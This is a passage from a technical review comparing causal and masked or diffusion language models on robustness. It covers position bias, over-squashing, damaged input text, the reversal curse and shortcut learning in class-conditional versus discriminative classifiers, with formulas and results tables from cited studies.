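$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-xm}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes from that token to the current position. In a 12-layer network, a token three positions back has 364 routes, while the current token has one. The formula peaks at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.5$, the peak is 17 tokens back in a 12-layer network and 35 tokens back in a 24-layer one. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

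The experiments tested the theory on small attention-only networks, not pretrained language models. Each input contained eight labelled items followed by a new item, and the network had to find the matching item and return its label. In training, the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. Even so, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly with every positional encoding tested.

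Another experiment compared causal and unrestricted attention in two-layer networks, this time using training data in which the correct item was always first or last. Without positional encodings, the causal networks learned to favour the first position but not the last, while the unrestricted networks did not show the same preference for the first. With positional encodings, both kinds of network learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. That pattern did not appear after training on evenly distributed data, so it depends on the data as well as the architecture.

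Trained language models do not concentrate everything on the first token, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to the residual connections. They describe each layer by

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the share that comes from attention. They prove that influence still converges on the first token if the shares $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity over infinitely many layers, but not if their sum is finite. A fixed share of one half is therefore not enough to prevent convergence. In the four-token example, it only slows it down, with the weight of "soup" reaching 0.79 after eight layers instead of 0.99.

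The researchers estimated $\lambda_t$ separately for each layer of pretrained causal models and compared the predicted influence of each position with its measured influence. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a calculation without residual connections. Assuming a fixed share of one half was about as inaccurate as omitting residual connections. The profiles were often U-shaped, with early and recent tokens having more influence than those in the middle. Because the profiles are averages over many texts, they describe how much a position usually matters, not the effect of a particular typo.

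### Over-squashing and representational collapse

A causal model that predicts the next token has to gather everything relevant from the text into the vector at the last position. Over-squashing is the loss of information when too much has to pass through vectors of fixed size. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, which pass information between linked points. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derive a limit on how strongly the final vector $y_n$ can respond to a small change in the input vector $v_i$:

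$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{\text{routes } i \to n}\ \prod_{\text{steps}} \bar\alpha .$$

The weight of each step in a route, $\bar\alpha$, is the attention weight rescaled for normalisation, plus 1 for the residual connection if the step stays at the same position. Early tokens have many more routes to the final vector than late ones, so they have more chances to affect it.

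The derivation treats each normalisation step as a constant and the attention weights as independent of the input, so it leaves out the case where a typo redirects attention. The formula is also only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that early tokens actually have more influence. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour recent tokens during training, which would explain why they can retrieve information well from both ends of a long text.

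Their other main result concerns representational collapse, in which different texts produce almost the same final vector. They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. As the sequence gets longer, the extra token receives a smaller share of the attention, and the two final vectors become arbitrarily close. The proof assumes that the vectors are bounded and that the effect of the positional encoding fades with distance. The extra token has to be a repetition because the proof includes residual connections, which would carry a different last token's vector forward and could keep the two final vectors apart.

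This collapse is consistent with the finding that causal models map different inputs to different vectors, because vectors that differ in exact arithmetic can become identical when a computer rounds them. The model must then give the same answer to both texts. The collapse happens because attention is diluted, which is not specific to causal models, though the proof relies on causal attention to keep all the earlier vectors unchanged.

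Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, a causal model. When the input was a row of ones, adding another one made almost no difference to the final vector after about 50 digits. With random digits the difference shrank more slowly, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in zero. It began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits, but did much better when the zero came first. A hint to check carefully helped considerably, so the information about the zero can't have been lost completely. Both models date from 2024, and the Gemini test did not examine the model's internal vectors.

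If changing one token barely changes a model's output, a typo in that token will do little harm, but the output will also fail to reflect a "not" in the same position.

### Damaged text in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

*How Perturbations Propagate*, a study from September 2026, follows damage from the input to the output of trained causal models. The researchers used 300 passages from Wikipedia, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They damaged the text in six ways and measured the loss and the output divergence, which is the share of the generated continuation that changes. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2, whose loss on clean text was 3.92:

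| Damage | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Output divergence at 5% | Output divergence at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The percentages are not equivalent across rows. Changing 5% of characters puts an error in about 23% of five-letter words, so typos appear severe partly because of how the study counts them. The loss also seems to include the model's predictions of the damaged tokens themselves. A random token is hard to predict even for a model that handles the rest of the text well, so output divergence is a better measure of how far the damage spreads.

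Typos and random characters changed GPT-2's internal vectors the most, but they also split words into different tokens, so some of the measured difference comes from comparing positions that no longer match. Both lowered the estimated number of dimensions the vectors occupy in the early layers, while random tokens raised it the most.

To find the attention heads that pass damage on, the researchers ran GPT-2 on damaged text and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on the intact text. The damage consisted of either random tokens or shuffled tokens, both of which leave the number of tokens unchanged. The loss recovered most when they restored heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to. The correlation between a head's copying score and the recovery was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. These heads plausibly pass damage on by copying wrong tokens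 forward, but the correlation does not establish this because the heads differ in other respects too.

The researchers also compared random tokens with deliberately harmful ones. They chose positions at random and used the model's gradients to list 50 replacements likely to raise the loss at each position. They tried them all and kept the worst one. A control text had random tokens at exactly the same positions. The losses were:

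| Model | Chosen, 5% | Random, 5% | Chosen, 30% | Random, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

In the smallest GPT-2, the chosen tokens raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as the random ones at both rates. In all the other models, they also increased both loss and output divergence more than the random tokens did. An attacker who could also choose the positions would presumably do even more damage.

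The newer Qwen2.5 models were not consistently more robust than the GPT-2 models. Their average loss rose by 0.86 more with 30% random tokens, but by 0.30 less with shuffled tokens. The two families use different tokenizers, which makes their losses hard to compare.

The study did not report results by position, so it doesn't show whether early errors do more harm than late ones. It also included no encoders. Other experiments have measured the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on edited text, but the two models differ in more than their attention pattern.

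### Altered examples in a prompt

A prompt can also contain whole examples, and changing one can affect the answer to a new question. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (July 2026) compares the causal objective, which uses only the earlier examples (a prefix context), with the masked objective, which uses all the other examples (a leave-one-out context).

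The theory treats the examples as an unordered set and leaves out positional encodings, so it excludes position bias from the start. The researchers prove that the prediction changes by at most a constant times the distance between two sets of examples. If one of $k$ examples changes from $z$ to $z'$, it follows that

$$\lVert \text{change in prediction} \rVert \le \frac{L}{k}\,\lVert z - z' \rVert,$$

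where the constant $L$ depends on the model's weights. More examples dilute an error in any one of them, just as the even weights of 0.25 do in the four-token example. The two objectives could still produce different values of $L$, and the theory does not compare them.

Prompts are often shorter than the contexts a model had in training. The causal objective includes practice with short contexts, so one might expect it to have an advantage here. The researchers bound the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best available predictor, for a model trained on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each and tested with $k \le N$ examples. For both objectives, the bound is of the order of

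$$T^{-1/s} + N^{-1/d} + k^{-1/d} + N^{-1}.$$

Here $s$ reflects how varied the tasks are, and $d$ is the number of dimensions of an example, counting both question and answer. The term $k^{-1/d}$ depends only on the length of the prompt, so further pretraining cannot reduce it.

If the test tasks come from a different family than the training tasks, the bound gains a term proportional to the distance between the two families. For example, a model might learn from lines with gentle slopes and then have to predict points on steep ones. The added term has the same form for both objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect either to handle the shift better.

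Models with the same error bound can perform differently, because a bound can be far above the actual error. In the researchers' linear-regression test, each example has 20 input numbers and one answer, so $d = 21$. Halving the term $k^{-1/21}$ would take about two million times as many examples. But in the test, both a masked and a causal model came close to the standard least-squares solution once the prompt held more than 20 examples.

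The two models also performed similarly on decision trees and small neural networks. Their results were still similar when the answers in the regression prompts contained noise, which neither model had encountered in training. This is some evidence that the objectives are about equally robust to noisy examples, but only for numerical tasks in small models trained from scratch.

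## Facts learned in one direction only

A causal model can fail on an undamaged question if the question reverses the order in which the training text stated a fact. Suppose every training sentence about a fictional film director puts her name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". After training, the model can complete "Daphne Barrington is", but it does no better than chance when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

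### The first experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts of this kind, which it could not have met in pretraining. Thirty facts always had the name first and thirty always had the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements work both ways. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions about the one-way facts:

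| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score is only 50% partly because the model had to reproduce whole descriptions exactly. In the reverse direction, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the set, so it had not learned the reverse even partially. More data, other training settings and a different model (Llama 7B) made no difference.

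The group also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. GPT-4 named the celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, and because the model may have avoided answering questions about private individuals.

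### Why next-token prediction allows it

Treat the fact as two items, a name $x_1$ and a description $x_2$. The chain rule of probability allows two ways of factoring their joint probability:

$$\log p(x_1, x_2) = \log p(x_1) + \log p(x_2 \mid x_1)$$
$$\log p(x_1, x_2) = \log p(x_2) + \log p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

For any distribution, $p(x_1, x_2)$ equals both $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ and $p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$. If the name $x_1$ always comes first, causal training fits only the terms in the first product, but answering the reverse question requires $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ from the second. The probability of a text of $T$ tokens can be factored in $T!$ orders, and causal training covers one of them.

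The probability of a name given a description can be computed from the other terms in Bayes' rule. If a model has learned 30 name-first facts perfectly, someone could use it to answer a reverse question by computing the probability of the description after each of the 30 names and picking the name that makes it highest. A class-conditional classifier does the same with labels. But when a model generates an answer, it starts from the description, and training has not taught it to go from there to the name.

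*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows the asymmetry in a one-layer Transformer. Let $Y_{B,A}$ be the amount by which an input token $A$ raises the score of $B$ as the output. When the model learns to predict $B$ in "A is B", training raises $Y_{B,A}$. The reverse question depends on $Y_{A,B}$, whose gradient is exactly zero because $B$ is not an input to that prediction. In a two-token version that starts from zero, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability stays at chance. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports the same failure in small Transformers with different vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers and positional encodings.

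### Four objectives on the same facts

If the order of prediction is the problem, training in many orders should solve it. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, tested this with four objectives:

- the causal objective
- the causal objective on each text and on a copy with its tokens in reverse order
- the masked objective at a fixed rate of 15%, 40% or 85%
- the masked objective at a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which amounts to masked diffusion

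One task used random pairs of two-token keys and values. Another used invented biographies of 10,000 people, with questions that went from name to birth date or back. The third, WikiReversal, used Wikipedia passages and questions about them. These are the accuracies in percent, with the forward direction first:

| Objective | Key–value pairs | Biographies | WikiReversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 14 / 4.3 |
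| Causal, with reversed copies | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | not given |
| Masked, best fixed rate | 27 / 28 | 8 / 8 | 3.4 / 2.7 |
| Masked, uniform rate | 100 / 100 | 100 / 68 | 11 / 7.9 |

Only the uniform rate gave good results in both directions on the invented data. On WikiReversal, its reverse score was the best but still low at 7.9%, and the causal model did better on forward questions. Mistral 7B, a larger, pretrained causal model, reached 21% forward and 5.2% in reverse after fine-tuning. Its reverse score was about the same before fine-tuning, so it learned almost nothing in that direction.

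Copies reversed token by token fail because most names have more than one token. Such a copy of the Barrington sentence teaches the model to produce "Barrington Daphne" after "Time Through Journey A", which doesn't help it answer an ordinary question. The copy has to reverse the order of the names and phrases but leave each one intact.

Training with a uniform masking rate also takes longer. On the biographies, forward accuracy reached its maximum early, while reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 steps. The main comparison used GPT-2 for causal training, BERT for fixed-rate masking and an encoder–decoder for uniform-rate masking, so the architecture changed along with the objective. Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they trained the encoder–decoder with every objective, although the attention pattern still differed between objectives.

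### Why a fixed masking rate can fail

The fixed-rate models did about equally badly in both directions on the key–value pairs, so their problem was not a preferred direction. Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons for it. The first concerns answers of several tokens. If part of a name is visible, the model can complete it from that part without using the description. To learn the link between the two, it needs examples in which the whole name is hidden and the description is visible. For a name of $m$ tokens, a description of $k$ tokens and a masking rate $r$, the chance of such an example is

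$$r^m(1-r)^k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{m!\,k!}{(m+k+1)!}$$

on average when $r$ is uniform. With a two-token description, this gives:

| Masking rate | Two-token name | Eight-token name |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 in 62 | 1 in 5.4 million |
| 40% | 1 in 17 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 85% | 1 in 62 | 1 in 160 |
| Uniform | 1 in 30 | 1 in 495 |

Names and descriptions vary in length, so no single fixed rate suits every fact. A uniform rate provides a reasonable number of useful examples for both lengths, though it is not the best for either.

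This can't be the whole explanation. The key–value pairs have two-token answers, for which a 40% rate gives more useful examples than a uniform one, yet the 40% model scored only 16% in reverse. The second reason is that a fixed-rate model always trains with about the same share of the text hidden, but when it generates an answer, that share can be quite different and changes with every token it fills in.

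Ordinary masked training sometimes works. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, BERT-large scored 86.4% on reverse questions about invented celebrities after training on data in which many other facts appeared in both orders.

### What masked training stores

Masking alone does not fully explain why reversal works. Hiding the name in "A is B" gives "□ is B", which trains the model to predict $A$ from a $B$ on its right. In the reverse question, "B is □", the $B$ is on the left. Jeon and colleagues argue that the model can still use what it learned if its positional encoding affects only where attention goes, not the content that attention passes on. The model then uses the same entry $Y_{A,B}$ for both orders.

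They tested this by training one-layer masked diffusion models on sequences that contained each pair in only one order. On ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with learned position vectors, 43.1% with rotary encoding, and 99.8% with a simple distance bias on the attention scores. BERT also uses learned position vectors, which mix position into the content. All three models scored above 98% in the forward direction. A causal model scored 0% in reverse.

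The masked models still seem to store the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports that reverse accuracy fell to 0% when the name was no longer hidden in training, on all three datasets where this was tried. It also found that the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Separate storage fits the one-layer theory, in which $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are separate numbers. Masked training adjusts both, while causal training on one order adjusts only one.

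### Large masked diffusion models

The advantage also appears in models with billions of parameters. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned five models on facts in one direction and tested them in both. These are the accuracies in percent on two of their datasets, one about parents and children and one (T-REx) with a wider range of facts:

| Model | Type | Learned parent to child, reverse | Learned child to parent, reverse | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse |
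|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | masked diffusion | 48.3 | 43.7 | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B | masked diffusion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | causal | 15.9 | 6.9 | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | causal | 0.5 | 1.4 | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | causal | 3.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The most informative comparison is between Dream and Qwen2.5, because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. Dream's later training with masked diffusion and bidirectional attention was enough to change the result. Qwen3.5 is a reasoning model, but the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left it almost no room to reason.

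An earlier test gave a less clear result. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced LLaDA, used 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems and asked models for the next or the previous line, without fine-tuning. LLaDA scored 48.8% forward and 42.4% in reverse, compared with 75.9% and 38.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and 82.7% and 34.3% for GPT-4o. LLaDA's gap is small mainly because its forward score is low. Its 4.4-point lead over Qwen2.5 in reverse could be due to chance with 496 pairs.

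### Changing the data for causal models

Developers can also keep the causal objective and change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed copy. With the same amount of computing, these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones.

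In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0% of reverse questions about invented celebrities after training on text that put a masked copy of each fact before the intact one. It answered almost none after ordinary causal fine-tuning. Training with masked copies helped less with facts about nonsense words, where the model answered only 16.7% of reverse questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) argues that a causal model can learn to reverse facts from added examples that do not state them in reverse. Its proof covers a one-layer Transformer.

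### Recall in recent large models

The problem is smaller in large models trained on much of the web. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They asked each model, in both directions, about the facts it could reproduce when given the preceding passage. Without thinking (writing intermediate text before the answer), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts in the direction of the Wikipedia text and 74% in reverse. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

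GPT-5 may have learned both directions from examples, because a fact that runs one way in Wikipedia may run the other way elsewhere on the web. This result therefore does not mean that GPT-5 has overcome the limits of causal training. In the fine-tuning experiments, where researchers control the order, causal models still fail almost completely when the order is reversed.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models hold the two-way association but fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question puts the candidate names in the prompt, so a model can work forward from each name to the description. It may therefore need only the forward association. Thinking may help in a similar way, by letting the model write down candidates and check them.

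### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The failure almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. After showing GPT-3 models three worked examples, Berglund and colleagues gave them a statement in one order and asked for it in the other. The models answered every question correctly in seven of eight tests and 96.7% of questions in the eighth, and the smallest model had 350 million parameters. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models often generalise more flexibly from facts in a prompt than from the same facts in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuned models could still reverse some facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers improved fine-tuning by expanding the training data with inferences of the kind that models make from a prompt.

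It is fair to call the reversal failure a lack of robustness when a model answers from memory, because a user who asks for the same fact in the reverse direction may get a wrong answer. But the failure comes from what training stored, not from how the model processes its input. Giving the model a document that states the fact can fix the failure, but would not help with a typo. The failure also differs from position bias within a prompt. A text classifier has the whole review in its input, so the reversal results give no reason to expect a causal classifier to handle damaged reviews worse than a masked diffusion one.

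A robust model should not reverse every relation, since "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with one-way relations among three items. A causal model trained on copies with the order of the items reversed drew the false reverse conclusion 44% of the time. Marking the reversed copies with extra tokens eliminated these errors, and the uniform-rate masked model made none.

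## Why classifiers learn shortcuts and class-conditional models do so less

The order of prediction also matters when a model learns about a text $x$ and its label $y$. Their joint probability can be factored as either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$.

A classifier trained with the classification objective (usually called discriminative) learns only $p(y \mid x)$, so it can ignore any word it doesn't need to predict the label. A class-conditional classifier (usually called generative) learns $p(x \mid y)$, so it has to model every word. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that class-conditional classifiers therefore depend less on shortcuts. Their experiment on text supports this, but a 2026 study found the opposite on the same dataset.

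### How a shortcut uses up the training signal

Let $z_k$ be a classifier's score for label $k$ before the softmax. If the correct label is $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y].$$

The gradient at the output is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The gradient for each weight is a weighted sum of these differences. With two labels and a probability of 0.5 for each, the output gradient has a squared length of 0.5. Once the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the squared length is 0.0002. The text then has almost no effect on further training, whether the classifier relied on the reviewer's opinion or on a shortcut.

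In the 1,000 restaurant reviews, mentioning soup predicts a negative label 95% of the time. Suppose a classifier has learned only this shortcut and gives the label it predicts a probability of 95%. Each of the 950 typical reviews now produces a gradient of 0.05 for each label's score, a tenth of its initial size, while each of the 50 exceptions produces 0.95. The classifier could fit these exceptions by learning to look for opinions instead of soup, but a large network can also memorise them by incidental details, such as a restaurant's name. After that, the gradient is small on every review, and the classifier may never learn what "not good" means.

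A class-conditional model has a loss term for every word. The shortcut helps it predict "soup" in a negative review but doesn't help it predict "not good". To predict those words better, it has to learn that they are more common in negative reviews. Much of its training also goes into predicting words like "the" and "was", which carry little information about the label.

The gradient of a next-token model does not fade in the same way. If the next token really is drawn from a distribution $p$ and the model predicts $p$ exactly, the expected squared length of the output gradient is

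$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - e_y \rVert^2 = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 for the token that occurs. For four equally likely tokens this comes to 0.75, even though the model can't improve.

A model can therefore have large gradients on single examples even after it has stopped learning. The four tokens occur equally often, so their gradients average to zero. A classifier trained on coin flips would also keep an expected squared gradient of 0.5 forever. The better argument for class-conditional training is that some of its loss terms can fall only if the model links the relevant words to the label.

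### Gradients on CivilComments

Li and colleagues tested the idea on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. Annotators also marked whether each comment mentions any of eight demographic groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. These mentions correlate with the label, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut. For worst-group accuracy, each combination of a label and a mentioned demographic group counts as one group.

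The researchers measured the length of the gradient for all the weights, averaged separately over majority examples and over a minority group, toxic comments that mention Black people. They divided each model's values by its own majority average at epoch 5:

| Model | Majority examples | Minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classification objective | falls quickly towards zero | starts high, then falls |
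| Class-conditional | rises slightly | about the same as for the majority |

The first row matches the account of the soup classifier. The second row is weaker evidence, because a next-token model's gradients would stay large anyway. Li and colleagues point out that these gradients never reach zero, since the model can always make a single text more probable.

### The same network with the label first or last

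The most informative test compared three causal Transformers with the same architecture and number of parameters, each trained from scratch in a different way. For the first two, the label comes after the comment. One learns to predict only the label, and the other also learns to predict the comment's words. The third is a class-conditional classifier, so the label comes first.

| What the model learns | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Worst-group accuracy |
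|---|---|---|
| $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The model in the middle row predicts the same words as the class-conditional model, but its worst-group accuracy is no better than when training on the label alone. The class-conditional model's advantage therefore can't come simply from learning better features by predicting words. By the chain rule, both models learn the same joint distribution, so a perfect model would give the same answers in either order. But in the middle-row model the label comes after the text, so it can't help predict any of the words. Only the final loss term links the text to the label, and that term shrinks as the classifier becomes confident.

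The gain of 26 points in the worst group comes with a loss of almost 12 points overall. This leaves the class-conditional model at 79.8%, below the score of a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic. In a later study of the same dataset, *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026), two very small models scored 88.6% overall and 0% in the worst group, which are the scores such a classifier would get. About 11% of comments are therefore toxic. If the class-conditional model catches between 60% and 100% of them, it must wrongly flag 18% to 23% of the harmless comments, which would be a serious problem for a website that removes flagged comments automatically.

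Part of the trade-off may come from the threshold for calling a comment toxic. Bayes' rule multiplies $p(x \mid y)$ by the label's base rate $p(y)$, but Li and colleagues describe their text classifier as choosing the label with the lower loss. Including the base rate would favour "non-toxic" by a factor of almost eight. A model trained on $p(y \mid x)$ learns the base rate from the data, so it is less likely to call a comment toxic. We can't tell from the published scores how much of the 26 points would remain if both models flagged the same share of comments.

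Other results from the same paper suggest that the answer is less than 26. A standard encoder, also trained from scratch, scored 53.3 in the worst group, far above the 35.7 of the causal model. An encoder trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments scored 58.1, only 3.3 points below the class-conditional model, and its overall accuracy was 90.1. The paper covers four image benchmarks too. The table gives ordinary accuracy first and then accuracy in the worst group or on data from a new source:

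| Benchmark | Standard classifier | Standard, labels balanced | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photos) | 88.8 / 32.2 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 92.4 / 50.5 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 / 78.3 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 / 27.5 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6 / 53.3 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

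The class-conditional models have the highest second score on all five benchmarks. On Waterbirds, Camelyon and FMoW, they are also the most accurate on ordinary data. Those three comparisons are between a diffusion model with 395 million parameters and much smaller image classifiers, but larger versions of the classifiers did not close the gap. On CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the labels achieves most of the benefit with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy, so the text results are among the weakest in the paper.

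Another drawback of class-conditional models is that they need one pass per label. Two passes are manageable for toxicity, but sorting customer messages into 50 topics would take 50.

### When the advantage disappears

Li and colleagues use a simple artificial dataset to study when class-conditional classifiers do better. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each example has three kinds of feature:

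- a core feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$
- a shortcut, equal to $yB$ with probability $\rho = 0.9$ and to $-yB$ otherwise
- about a thousand noise features that have nothing to do with the label

Their class-conditional method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class, with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It scores an input by a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$, where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the class means.

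With unlimited data, these weights are easy to work out. The core feature's class means are 2 apart and its variance is $\sigma^2$, so its weight is $2/\sigma^2$. The shortcut has means of $0.8B$ and $-0.8B$ and a variance of $B^2(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.36B^2$, so its weight is $1.6B / 0.36B^2 = 4.44/B$. When the core feature has its typical size of 1 and the shortcut its size of $B$, they contribute $2/\sigma^2$ and $4.44$ to the score. The ratio is

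$$\frac{\text{shortcut's contribution}}{\text{core feature's contribution}} = \frac{4.44}{2/\sigma^2} \approx 2.22\,\sigma^2.$$

The size of the shortcut, $B$, cancels out. What matters is how reliable the core feature is:

| | $\sigma = 0.15$ | $\sigma = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature's contribution | 88.9 | 5.6 |
| Shortcut's contribution | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ratio | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy when the shortcut agrees with the label | almost 100% | 99.9% |
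| Accuracy when the shortcut contradicts the label | almost 100% | 63% |

At $\sigma = 0.6$, the core feature alone would give 95% accuracy in both groups. Using the shortcut raises LDA's overall accuracy to 96% but lowers its accuracy by 32 points on examples where the shortcut is wrong. Learning all the features does not stop a class-conditional model from using a shortcut. The model weights each feature by how consistently it goes with the label, and avoids the shortcut only if a more consistent feature is available.

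Logistic regression, the comparison method, is the classification objective with a linear model. With unlimited data, it would give the shortcut a contribution of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$, half what LDA gives it. LDA gives the shortcut too much weight because it treats a two-valued feature as normally distributed. At $\sigma = 0.6$, logistic regression with unlimited data would reach 97.5% accuracy overall and 84% where the shortcut is wrong, beating LDA on both. Li and colleagues also found LDA consistently worse at this setting in their simulations with limited data.

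At $\sigma = 0.15$, both methods would nearly ignore the shortcut with unlimited data, so LDA has an advantage there only when data is scarce. With a thousand noise features and few examples, logistic regression can separate the training data perfectly in many ways. Training pushes it towards the solution with the widest margin between the classes, and a large shortcut needs only a small weight to widen the margin. In the simulations, LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples.

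Li and colleagues then varied the sizes of the shortcut and the noise, with 32 training examples. LDA did better on every measure when the noise features were large, because logistic regression overfitted to them, and logistic regression did better on every measure when they were small. At intermediate noise sizes, logistic regression was more accurate on ordinary data and LDA on shifted data, which is also the pattern on CivilComments. Toxicity is often hard to judge from a comment's wording, so the core features in that dataset may resemble the $\sigma = 0.6$ case more than the $\sigma = 0.15$ one. But $\sigma$ can't be measured from a set of comments, so the example can't be used to predict which method will do better on a new text dataset.

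### Earlier evidence from text

The argument about fading gradients is older than these experiments. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, used it to motivate a model that learns to predict the question from the answer and a passage. They built training sets of about 1,000 questions with a deliberate shortcut. If the answer was a person, for example, the passage mentioned only one person, so a model could answer without reading the question. The test passages mentioned several. These are the shares of exactly correct answers:

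| Model | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item of the right type | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| BiDAF, predicts the answer | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet, predicts the answer | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Class-conditional model | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

BiDAF and QANet, two strong systems of the time, did little better than always picking the first candidate. The class-conditional model had to account for every word of the question, so it learned to use them. This is clearer evidence than the CivilComments result, because the gain is over 20 points in all three sets and the shortcut is known exactly. But the models also differed in architecture, and the class-conditional one had a second training stage that taught it to rank the right answer above wrong ones.

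MNLI and similar datasets pair a premise with a hypothesis, and the shortcut often lies in the hypothesis. Words such as "not" and "nobody" are common in hypotheses labelled "contradiction", for instance. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, proposed predicting the premise $P$ from the hypothesis $H$ and the label. By Bayes' rule,

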